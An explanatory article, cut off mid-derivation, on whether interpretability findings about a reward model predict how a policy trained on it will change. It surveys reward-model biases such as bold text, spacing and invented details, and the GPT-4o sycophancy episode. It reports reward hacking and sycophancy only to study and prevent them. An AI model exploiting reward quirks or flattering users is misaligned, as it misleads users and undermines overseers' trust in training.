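# Predicting how a policy will change from interpretability analyses of its reward model

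## What is a reward model, and what is there to predict?

A reward model is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how good the response is. Developers use reward models to train language models. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, and a model produces too many answers during training for people to rate, so the reward model stands in for human raters. The language model being trained, called the policy, produces responses, receives scores for them, and shifts toward the kinds of response that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through ChatGPT.

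The policy learns from this procedure only through the reward model's scores, so understanding the reward model well enough might make it possible to predict what the policy will become. Researchers have several ways of finding out what a reward model responds to, but it is less clear how much those findings can tell us about the trained policy.

### Building the reward model

Reward models are trained on comparisons. Developers collect prompts, sample two or more responses to each, and ask people (or, increasingly, another language model) which response is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a figure of 33,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method much later work followed. Raters ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs.

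The developers then take a language model and add a small linear layer, the scalar head, which turns the network's internal state at the last token of the response into a single number r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the response. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) To fit this number to the comparisons they need some assumption about how scores relate to human choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

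P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the network to minimise −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over all the pairs. This loss is large when the rejected response has a much higher score than the chosen one. Developers usually make only one pass through the data because these models overfit quickly.

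The formula uses only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 points to every response to a prompt would not change the fit, so a score of 3.2 means nothing on its own. The loss also does not account for why people chose one response over another. If the winning responses were clearer and also had bold headings, the network can fit the data by scoring responses on clarity, bold headings, or a mixture of the two.

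### Training a policy against it

Formally a policy is a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses to each prompt. Training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, which is normally a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating examples. The standard objective is to find the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the policy's own responses to prompts from a training set. The text that the reward model scores therefore changes as the policy changes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that, for this reason, testing the reward model on a fixed collection of responses can mislead if the policy's responses look different from those in the collection.

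The second term penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it becomes large when the policy often writes things that the reference policy would almost never have written. The coefficient β multiplies this divergence, so a larger β means weaker optimisation. *RLBFF* (2025), which combines human feedback with checkable criteria, tried β values of 0.01 and 0.05 in policy training and settled on 0.01. According to Lambert, many training runs for reasoning models omit the penalty. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses β for the reciprocal of this coefficient, so in its formulas a larger β means stronger optimisation.

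Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. A finding such as "bold text adds 0.3 to the score" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing β, or at least how much the scores vary.

The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimised hard enough against it will reach outputs where the approximation fails. This is called overoptimisation. The reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Lambert's examples are wordy, confident answers that are no more helpful than before, and the repetition of rare tokens that raise the score because of some quirk in the reward model's training.

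Several methods optimize the objective or something close to it. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) samples responses, scores them, and uses an additional network to estimate the reward expected from each point in a response onward. It then makes tokens that led to more reward than expected more probable, and the others less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than a fixed fraction of its old value in one round.

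Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use the additional network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Responses that score above the group's average become more probable. Because of the division, a small difference in reward can have as much effect when a group's scores are close together as a large difference has when they are spread out.

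Best-of-N involves no training. For each prompt, the developer samples N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Raising N has a similar effect to lowering β, although Lambert notes that PPO typically moves much further from the reference policy, in KL divergence, than best-of-N does.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The objective above has an exact solution, so the reward can be written in terms of the policy as β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss on the policy itself. The reward is therefore implicit in the ratio between the trained policy and the reference policy. Since the trained policy does not exist until training is over, there is no separate reward model to examine beforehand.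 One could fit an ordinary reward model to the same comparisons and study that, but DPO would not be optimising it.

### Judges and rubrics

Some scorers have no scalar head. A generative reward model is a language model that gives its judgement in words. The one in *RLBFF* answers "Yes" or "No", and the reward is computed from the probabilities of those two words. Developers also use rubrics, which break quality down into explicit criteria (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). A language model judges each criterion, and a formula combines the judgements into one number. The judge may need training to do this reliably. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained a smaller judge to reproduce the median credit that several frontier models gave sampled responses on each criterion. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites technical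 reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, among others, as signs that such rewards now matter in large-scale training.

All of these supply the r(x, y) in the objective, and for each we can ask what raises or lowers its output. A judge that applies a written rubric may respond to things that aren't in it, even though the rubric itself is easier to read than a network's weights. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), a study of formatting biases, GPT-4 acting as a judge sometimes chose the response with worse content because it had bold text and looked more polished.

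### Four quantities, and bold text as the example

Bold text is a good running example because it is easy to detect. In Markdown, the formatting language of most chatbots, a pair of asterisks on each side of a phrase makes it bold, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures bold text by counting those pairs. The example is also realistic, because a very slight preference for bold text among raters could plausibly make a reward model's scores strongly favor it. *From Lists to Emojis* added a small number of comparisons in which the bold response won to a reward model's training data. Bold responses had a win rate of 61% under the reward model when these additions made up 0.14% of the data, 66% at 0.35%, and 88% at 0.7%.

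Suppose a developer has a reward model like this one and a reference policy, and wants to predict how the policy's use of bold text will change. The numbers that follow are invented.

*Sensitivity* is how much the reward changes when one feature of a response changes and the rest stays fixed. For example, the developer takes plain answers, puts the key phrases in bold without changing any words, and scores both versions. If the bold versions score 0.3 higher on average, the sensitivity to bold is +0.3. The answers can come from any source, so this measurement doesn't require a policy, only the reward model.

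The *reward gap* is the average reward of the policy's own responses that have the feature, minus the average reward of those that lack it. To measure it for bold text, the developer samples, say, 100 answers to each prompt, sorts them into bold and plain, and subtracts the plain answers' average score from the bold answers' average. Scores for different prompts are not comparable, so it is best to calculate the gap for each prompt and then average the gaps. The result might be +0.8. The gap can easily differ from the sensitivity, because this policy's bold answers may also be longer or better organised than its plain ones, and those differences may affect the scores too. Shapira and colleagues use the same kind of difference for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They take the average reward of answers that endorse a user's false belief and subtract the average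 reward of answers that do not.

*Prevalence* is the share of a policy's responses that show the feature, and measuring it doesn't involve a reward model. If 30 of every 100 answers from the reference policy contain bold text, the prevalence of bold text is 30%.

*Transfer* is the change in prevalence that training against the reward model causes. If the policy uses bold in 30% of its answers before training and 55% after, transfer is 25 percentage points, assuming the reward model caused the whole change. That assumption needs checking because developers often combine several reward signals and stages of training, and a before-and-after comparison would attribute to the reward model changes that other signals or stages caused.

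### What a prediction would have to deliver

The question is how well one can predict transfer from findings about sensitivity and the reward gap. A developer might want to predict only the direction of a change, such as whether bold text will become more or less common. A developer who has measured fifty features might want to know which will change most, so as to deal with those first. Predicting the amount, such as "from 30% to about 55%", is much harder, and the amount probably depends on β, the length of training and the policy as well as on the reward model.

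Developers mostly judge reward models by accuracy, the proportion of response pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as people do. Razin and colleagues cite several experiments in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily yield better policies. Even where accuracy does track overall quality, it is a single number and does not show which habits the policy will pick up.

A developer would want such predictions mainly because scoring responses with a reward model takes far less time and compute than training a policy. Each response takes one pass through the reward model, so scoring a thousand answers with and without bold text takes two thousand passes, or a few minutes on suitable hardware. By contrast, Lambert reports that the reinforcement learning run that produced the open reasoning model Olmo 3.1 Think 32B took nearly four weeks on 220 GPUs, or roughly 140,000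 GPU-hours. Training on human preferences is often shorter, but developers would not want to repeat even a modest run for every feature that might go wrong.

The reward model also exists before the trained policy, so a developer who finds that it overvalues bold text can still rebalance the comparisons, correct the score or raise β. Flaws in a policy are often found late, sometimes only once people are using it. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic. Lambert recounts a case in which a user reported feeling like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model responded admiringly. Overusing bold text is harmless by comparison, as is the habit of mentioning goblins that OpenAI's models later picked up, but a developer would rather learn about all three behaviours before training than after it.

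This works only if the predictions are right fairly often. A reward model will show some sensitivity to almost any feature you test. A developer who corrects all of these sensitivities wastes effort, and risks damaging useful scores, if most of them never affect the policy. And if the habits the policy learns come from features nobody tested, finding no problems in the reward model is falsely reassuring.

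## What can be learned by examining a reward model on its own?

A developer who suspects that a reward model overvalues bold text can check by scoring the same answers with and without bold. Most flaws are harder to find because nobody has thought to look for them. Researchers have developed several ways to search a reward model for whatever affects its score. Some need only the scores, while others need the network's weights. They also measure different quantities, which matters when predicting what a policy will learn.

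### Editing responses and comparing scores

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, give a precise definition of what edited pairs measure. They begin with an attribute A, which is a feature described in ordinary language, such as "triple spaces between words". For each prompt x they produce pairs of responses that differ only in A, and they define the reward model's bias strength as the average difference in score:

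R(A) = E[r(x, y with A) − r(x, y without A)]

This is the sensitivity to A, averaged over a set of prompts. A positive value is not necessarily a flaw, since a good reward model should reward some attributes, such as accuracy. Wang and colleagues therefore also have Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge each pair, as a stand-in for human raters. They count A as a bias if adding it raises the average reward but the judge chooses the version with A less than half the time.

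Language models edit the replies, with instructions to change only the attribute and to keep the length, style and tone about the same. Wang and colleagues used editing models from three companies, so that they would be less likely to mistake one editor's quirk for a bias of the reward model. When they showed edited pairs to another language model, it could nearly always identify the feature that differed. But a small edit can still change more than one thing. In one of their examples, the reply "I can't help with that" gains a suggestion to speak with a mental health professional and grows from five words to eighteen. If its score rises, the cause could be the suggestion, the extra length, or the fact that the user now gets some help.

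As a first check, they measured how seven formatting features affect the scores of Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that at the time ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Across 512 varied prompts, bold text was the only feature that raised the score. Across 64 requests for how-to guides, lists also raised it strongly. The model's sensitivity to formatting therefore depends on the prompts, so an average over varied prompts can hide a strong effect on one type of prompt.

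Wang and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find biases that nobody had suggested. They wrote 20 topics, ranging from Python debugging to conspiracy theories, and had a language model write prompts for each. Six open language models answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. A language model then compared answers to the same prompt and proposed features that were more common in the high-scoring ones. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 64 candidate features per topic. In each round, the program made edited pairs for every candidate, measured the change in reward and the judge's choices, and kept the candidates that did best on the two measures together. A language model then wrote four variations on each remaining candidate for the next round. After five rounds, the researchers retested the remaining candidates on new prompts with all three editors,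 and removed by hand any that seemed harmless.

This left 17 candidate biases from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 passed a strict significance test for both the reward model and the judge. The other 7 had passed all the earlier filters, which is a reason to be careful with lists of biases from less thorough searches.

The search's strangest result came about by accident. One of the sampled answers contained a typo, which led a language model to propose "minor spelling or typographical errors" as a candidate. Adding such errors lowered the reward by 0.40, and a variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra spacing between words, raised the reward by 0.91. The final version, triple spaces, raised it by 0.41, although the judge chose the triple-spaced answer in only 3% of pairs. The effect appeared on most, but not all, topics that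 call for conversational answers in plain text.

More worryingly, the search found that for questions about events that never happened, the reward model favoured short, uncited quotations attributed to a named official. Wang and colleagues suspected a more general bias, so they hand-wrote an attribute asking for specific, subtly false details about the event. Adding these details raised the reward by an average of 2.52, but the judge preferred the version with them only 15.6% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 2.52 points corresponds to a 93% chance that a person would choose the version with the invented details.

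To estimate how much the search missed, the researchers planted biases in an ordinary reward model. They added a fixed bonus to the scores of responses with a known feature (an opening such as "Sure", section headings, or lists), and added random noise to imitate everything else that affects a score. Then they checked whether the first step of the search proposed the planted feature. It often did, even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. This is only partly reassuring, because headings and lists are among the first things anyone would guess, and the language model may have proposed them whatever the scores were. The success rate also depended heavily on how common the feature was, and was highest when many of the sampled answers had it and many lacked it. These rates are rough because there were only ten trials per condition.

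Editing, unlike measuring the reward gap, works even for features a policy almost never shows. Wang and colleagues rejected the reward gap as an alternative definition of bias partly because rare features are hard to sample. But editing's ability to test such features also makes its results harder to use for prediction. None of the sampled answers contained triple spaces before editing, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may never learn biases so far from what the reference policy writes.

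Other researchers choose the features in advance. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, start from a single comparison by the reward model and edit the responses along a fixed list of attributes. Some edits reverse the model's choice and others leave it unchanged, which together show what the choice depended on. Averaging over many comparisons gives the model's overall sensitivity to each attribute. The method can fail because, as Jiang and colleagues note, there may be no edit that reverses a given choice. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured known biases in five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist despite earlier work on them. They also found biases toward the styles of particular language models and toward the order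 in which answers appear.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Edited pairs can only test features that a person or a language model has proposed. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided this limit by scoring every possible answer, which is feasible if the answer is a single token. They gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and tried every token in each model's vocabulary as the response. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. The ten models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and nine were from the top twenty on the RewardBench leaderboard.

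The rankings differed a great deal, even between two reward models from the same developer. One gave its highest scores to variants of "love", the other to variants of "freedom". Slurs and words for violence were at the bottom of one list, while the bottom of the other was mostly fragments of computer code. Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, even though the question was about the greatest thing ever. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately in the rejected responses of the training data, so the reward models learned to penalise the words themselves.

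The comparison with people used 1.8 million choices from about 12,500 users of EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.29 between the reward models and the website's users, and 0.55 between pairs of reward models. "Unconditional love" came first for five of the ten reward models, and "Sports bra" came first for one. The 0.29 is hard to interpret because the users aren't a representative sample and they saw pictures. The 0.55 is more informative. A finding about one of these reward models may not hold for another, even though they all score well on the same benchmark.

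Many of the reward models also gave higher scores to more common English words. After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word is, the effect was still significant in two to eight of the ten models, depending on the prompt. The reference policy presumably favours common words too, and the KL penalty keeps the policy close to it, so the effects of the reward and the penalty might add up. Christian and colleagues say this needs more work.

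To search for longer answers, they adapted an algorithm that other researchers had developed to find jailbreaks. It swaps tokens one at a time, using the reward model's gradients to choose promising swaps. The answers it found scored well but were barely English. One of the highest-scoring ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" A policy receives reward only for text it writes, and a policy that began with fluent text would be unlikely to produce answers like these.

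Scoring one-word answers has a similar limitation. It gives a complete ranking with no sampling error, but it doesn't hold other features fixed, so it doesn't measure sensitivity. It doesn't measure a reward gap either, because no policy wrote the answers. A developer would have to assume that a reward model that gives "freedom" a high score as a one-word answer also favours longer answers that emphasise freedom.

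### Where the preference for "freedom" came from

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced these differences to the language models that the reward models were built on. They put 54 versions of the question to the same ten reward models, using lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (individual achievement, as in "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, as in "love" and "friends"). Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than those built on Gemma did. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The effects were medium-sized.

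The same split appears in the probabilities that the underlying language models give to these words, both before and after instruction tuning. To compare two language models directly, Christian and colleagues used the mathematics behind DPO, which expresses a reward as the log of the ratio between two policies. One can therefore ask what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. The raw ratio is often enormous for junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

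score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p is the probability that Gemma gives the token and q is the probability Llama gives it. To test the formula, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to favour ten words associated with authority. The formula recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, it ranked "Freedom" first among roughly 85,500 tokens and "Love" second from last. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes.

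They then trained their own reward models from the two base models, with identical data and settings. The gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. Larger datasets left a smaller gap, and with about 100,000 comparisons the difference between Llama and Gemma was small. Reward models built on Qwen, from Alibaba, still differed from both after that much data. A pair of existing reward models still differed widely after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their developer used a training method that preserves more of the original language model.

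The experiments are good evidence that a reward model's scores depend partly on its base model as well as on its comparison data. Their implications for policies are less certain. Christian and colleagues write that the bias shows up in downstream language models, but their evidence is a list of the highest-scoring tokens, and they did not train a policy. Even if a policy did show such a bias, it would be hard to attribute it to the reward model, since a policy built on Llama might favour "freedom" because of its own pretraining.

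### Explanations in words

A list of tokens or sensitivities still needs interpretation. Researchers at OpenAI tried to produce something more readable. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, present ARGO, a method that looks for a written rubric that would lead a language model judge to make the same choices as the reward model. Formally, it looks for the rubric that minimises

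E[KL(P_RM(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) ‖ P_judge(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x, rubric))]

A language model writes candidate rubrics. A fixed judge applies each rubric to a set of response pairs, and the rubric's score is how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to write high-scoring rubrics, and its next prompt includes the results of earlier attempts.

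Sodhi and colleagues applied this to two reward models, one trained on the choices of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on the choices of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The first model's rubric describes concrete output such as code or lists as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies", and it also lists preferences for confident answers and acceptance of the user's premise. The second model's rubric penalises invented specifics and favours refusals of fewer than 60 words. A third reward model scored the visual design of web pages. Its rubric puts layout and typography above whether the page works, and in one example the model scored a page with broken buttons higher because it looked better.

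For the ordinary users' reward model, the rubrics reached about 76% accuracy on new pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Rubrics trained on people's original choices instead reached about 64%, probably because the reward model smooths out noise in those choices. Even the more accurate rubrics disagree with the reward model on about one pair in four, so they are missing something that affects its scores. Some of the agreement may also come from the judge's own preferences, especially because the later and better rubrics left more of the weighing to the judge. ARGO never edits a response to test a criterion, so a criterion can enter the rubric because it tends to accompany what the reward model responds to. For example, a rubric could favour bold text because answers that use it tend to be better organised.

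Sodhi and colleagues predict that training on the signals dominant among ordinary users could amplify a policy's flattery, as happened with GPT-4o, but they didn't train a policy to test this. They also say it is unclear whether removing a criterion from a rubric would remove the corresponding behaviour from a policy trained on that rubric.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines explanations in words with edited pairs. A language model, the explainer, reads a prompt and two responses and describes behaviours that might explain why one scored higher. To test each explanation, an editing model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. The explainer is first trained to imitate explanations from GPT-4o, then trained with DPO to favour explanations that pass both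 tests over ones that don't.

For FsfairX, one of three reward models in the study, the best version of the explainer passed both tests 48.44% of the time, even though it was trained to pass them. GPT-4o's explanations sound plausible, but they passed both tests only 35.57% of the time. The contrastive method of Jiang and colleagues, which uses a fixed list of attributes, passed 21.05% of the time. The tests are lenient, since they check only the direction of the change in score and not its size.

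He and colleagues used the explainer on 50 response pairs to find six suspicious patterns in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. These include padding, restating the user's context, and polished wording that adds nothing, such as "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" in place of "You can expect around 70% accuracy." They used these findings to retrain the reward model, but not to predict or examine a policy.

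### Looking inside the network

Apart from the search for longer answers, which used gradients, the methods so far take nothing from the reward model except its scores. With access to the weights, researchers can also ask which parts of the network produce a score. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for this purpose, starts from the scalar head of an ordinary reward model, which does a very simple calculation:

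r = w · h + b

Here h is the internal state that the head reads, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in the models Nadaf studied, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Each layer adds to h twice, once from its attention component (which moves information between tokens) and once from its MLP component (which processes each position separately). Because h is the running total of these additions, multiplying each one by w splits the reward into a sum of contributions, one from each component. Nadaf calls this component attribution.

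Nadaf applied it to two open reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM, each with 32 layers and 64 components. The final layer's MLP component was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 response pairs in each reported category. In the Skywork model, the last three MLP components dominated, and the difference in score between the better and worse response reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network.

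Nadaf used activation patching to test whether attribution shows where the preference is. Patching replaces one component's activity with its activity on the other response in the pair, reruns the rest of the network, and records how much the reward changes. If attribution identified the components that matter, the two methods should rank the components similarly, but the rank correlation (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) averaged −0.256 for the Skywork model and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On one pair from the Skywork model, the final MLP component had the largest attributed contribution, at 5.60 points, but patching the late MLP components had almost no effect. Patching the first layer's MLP component had the largest effect, at 30.31 points.

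Nadaf's explanation is that the network is redundant, so other paths make up for a missing late component, while everything downstream depends on the early ones. The comparison uses only one response pair per category, three for each reward model, so the exact correlations mean little. A large effect from the first layer is also unsurprising, since patching it changes the input to every later layer. Even so, attribution did not predict the effect of an intervention inside the reward model itself. Forecasting a policy also requires predicting the effect of a change, so an internal finding that fails this test is a poor basis for a forecast.

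Nadaf also looked for directions in the internal state that correspond to concepts. To find each one, Nadaf compared the network's activity on texts that show the concept with its activity on texts that don't, and took the direction that separates them. This method is closely related to the linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a feature from a network's activity. Nadaf then added multiples of each direction to the internal state and measured how the reward changed. In the Skywork model, "agreement" had the strongest effect of the six concepts, at about 1 point of reward per unit added.

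These directions may not capture what their names suggest. "Confidence" and "hedging" are close to opposites, but both raised the reward by similar amounts (0.77 and 0.71 per unit). When Nadaf scored pairs of confident and less confident responses with the same reward model, the confident ones scored lower. Sycophantic responses also scored much lower, despite the strong positive effect of "agreement". These tests used only two pairs each, so it may be their results that are wrong. Either way, the internal analysis and the response pairs give opposite results for confidence, so a developer would not know whether to expect a more or less confident policy.

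Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find features without researchers having to choose concepts in advance. An SAE learns to represent the network's internal state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, and researchers interpret each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs and Brinkmann, 2024) trained SAEs on six layers of a 7-billion-parameter reward model. It estimated how much each of the 32,000 features per layer affected the reward, then deleted the 300 most important ones, one at a time, to measure their actual effects. One feature responded to "I don't know", and deleting it raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Others responded to web addresses, which lowered the reward, and to admissions of error such as "You're right" and "I stand corrected", which raised it.

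They tested these features by writing new responses. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. Deleting the relevant features removed much of the gain but usually not all of it, so the features were real but incomplete causes. A commenter on the post counted strings in the reward model's training data and found a likely origin for one of the features. The string "https://" appeared only in the rejected response 940 times and only in the preferred response 199 times. The commenter also objected that odd, hand-written responses may show only that the reward model handles unfamiliar text badly, and that its scores might be more sensible on text that a policy would actually produce.

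It isn't clear that SAEs find more than simpler methods. Wang and colleagues report that their first attempts to find undesirable SAE features that raise the reward "were not as fruitful" as their search with edited pairs, though they think the approach deserves more study. Other groups rely more on SAEs. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model with an SAE built in, so that each score traces back to a small number of features. *SAFER* (2025) selects features whose activity differs most between chosen and rejected responses, keeps those that GPT-4o rates as highly relevant to safety, and tests them by using them to corrupt or clean the preference data.

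Some internal findings do pass a causal test. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on comparisons about helpfulness, harmlessness, or both. They identified the neurons that were most active on each type of data and switched them off. Accuracy on harmlessness tasks fell by an average of 12 points in the harmlessness models, and accuracy on helpfulness tasks fell by 7 points in the helpfulness models. Nearly half of the neurons they identified served both aims. They then copied the activity of these shared neurons into a reward model trained on both kinds of comparison. Activity from the helpfulness model and activity from the harmlessness model pushed its scores in opposite directions. This is good evidence about how these reward models work, but "helpfulness" is a much broader category than bold text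 or invented quotations, so it would support only a broad prediction about a policy.

People outside the company that owns a proprietary reward model also can't use methods that need its weights. Except for ARGO, all the studies in the table below examined open or purpose-built reward models with at most 27 billion parameters. None of the eight studies trained a policy against the reward model to test whether its findings carried over to the policy, although Nadaf and Sodhi et al. both propose experiments that would.

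| Method | Access needed | Quantity measured | Did the authors train a policy to check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited pairs and evolutionary search, by Wang and colleagues | Scores | Sensitivity to a described feature, and how often a judge prefers it | No. They retested the biases on unseen prompts |
| Scoring of every one-token answer, by Christian and colleagues in 2025 | Scores (gradients for longer answers) | Rank of each complete answer to a prompt | No. They compared the rankings with people's choices |
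| Tracing of values to the base model, by Christian and colleagues in 2026 | Scores, and the base model's probabilities | Ranks of agency and communion words | No. They trained new reward models |
| ARGO, by Sodhi and colleagues | Scores on response pairs | Agreement between the reward model and a judge with a rubric | No. They measured agreement on new pairs |
| RewardExplainer, by He and colleagues | Scores | Whether adding or removing a behaviour moves the score as expected | No. They retrained the reward model |
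| reward-lens, by Nadaf | Weights | Each component's contribution to the score, and the effect of patching it | No. Patching contradicted attribution |
| SAE features, by Riggs and Brinkmann | Weights | Change in score when a feature is deleted | No. They scored new hand-written responses |
| Neuron ablation, by Tanwar and Atanasova | Weights | Change in accuracy when neurons are switched off | No. They tested the reward models on benchmarks |

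## If the reward function were fully known, what would theory predict?

If a developer knew the score a reward model would give every possible response to every prompt, they could write down the policy that training is meant to approach, because the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. That solution depends on the reference policy as well as the reward, so predicting any particular behaviour requires knowing both.

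### The best policy is a reweighted reference policy

For a single prompt x, the policy that maximises the objective is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Each response's probability under the reference policy is multiplied by a weight, exp(r(x, y) / β), which grows exponentially with the response's score. Dividing by the normaliser Z(x), the average of this weight over the reference policy's responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

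The formula follows from ordinary calculus. *Learning When to Think* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, treats the probability of each response as a separate variable and adds a multiplier λ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

r(x, y) − β · (log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving this for π(y | x) gives π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) times a constant, which must be 1 / Z(x).

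Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, uses a different proof, which also shows that no other policy does as well. Rearranging the formula for π* expresses the reward in terms of π*, π_ref and Z(x). Substituting that expression into the objective turns it into

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π*(· | x))

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only maximum. The proof requires Z(x) to be finite. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that this is always true if the rewards have an upper limit. The paper also traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to work on optimal control in the 2000s, which language model researchers largely rediscovered.

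For any two responses to the same prompt, the formula gives

π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x) = (π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)) · exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / β)

A reward that is higher by β therefore multiplies a response's odds relative to another by e, or about 2.7. A difference of 5β multiplies them by about 148, and a difference of 10β by about 22,000. This makes β the natural unit for measuring reward.

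### Terms that depend only on the prompt cancel out

Suppose the reward model gives 5 extra points to every response to a particular prompt, perhaps because the prompt is polite. This multiplies both Z(x) and the weight of every response to that prompt by exp(5 / β), so the probabilities stay the same. The extra points could change the policy only if the policy affected which prompts it received, and it doesn't.

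The Bradley-Terry loss leaves exactly these terms undetermined, so the ambiguity in a reward model's scores doesn't affect the predicted policy, though it can mislead anyone analysing the scores. High scores for answers about cooking may come from something shared by all answers to cooking questions, in which case training would not make the policy talk about cooking more. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026), which approximates the result of training on a new reward by combining existing policies, removes the prompt-only part by subtracting the average score for each prompt. Calculating the reward gap separately for each prompt also removes it.

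### From single responses to behaviours

A developer seldom cares about the probability of one exact response. The question is usually how common some behaviour will be, such as using bold text or agreeing with a false belief. Let g(x, y) be a number that describes the behaviour, for example 1 if the response contains bold text and 0 if it doesn't, or the number of bold phrases. Theorem 1 of Shapira and colleagues gives the change in its average. With their β converted to the KL coefficient, the theorem becomes

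E_π*[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(r / β)) / Z(x)

The subscript "ref" means that the average or covariance is over the reference policy's responses to x. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is positive when they tend to be high together.

The proof starts with the average of g under π*, which is E_ref[g · exp(r / β)] / Z(x) because π* multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r / β) / Z(x). Subtracting E_ref[g] and putting both terms over Z(x) gives the numerator E_ref[g · exp(r / β)] − E_ref[g] · Z(x). Since Z(x) is E_ref[exp(r / β)], this numerator is the covariance of g and exp(r / β) under the reference policy.

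The theorem applies to any behaviour with a bounded measure, even if the reward model doesn't respond to the behaviour itself. It only matters whether the behaviour tends to occur in the responses with large weights. Everything on the right-hand side is an average over the reference policy's responses, so a developer could in principle estimate it by sampling and scoring responses, without training anything.

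### When a behaviour is either present or absent

Let p be the behaviour's prevalence in the reference policy's responses to a prompt. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r / β) over the responses that show the behaviour, and m₀ the average over those that don't. The theorem then simplifies to

change in prevalence = p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

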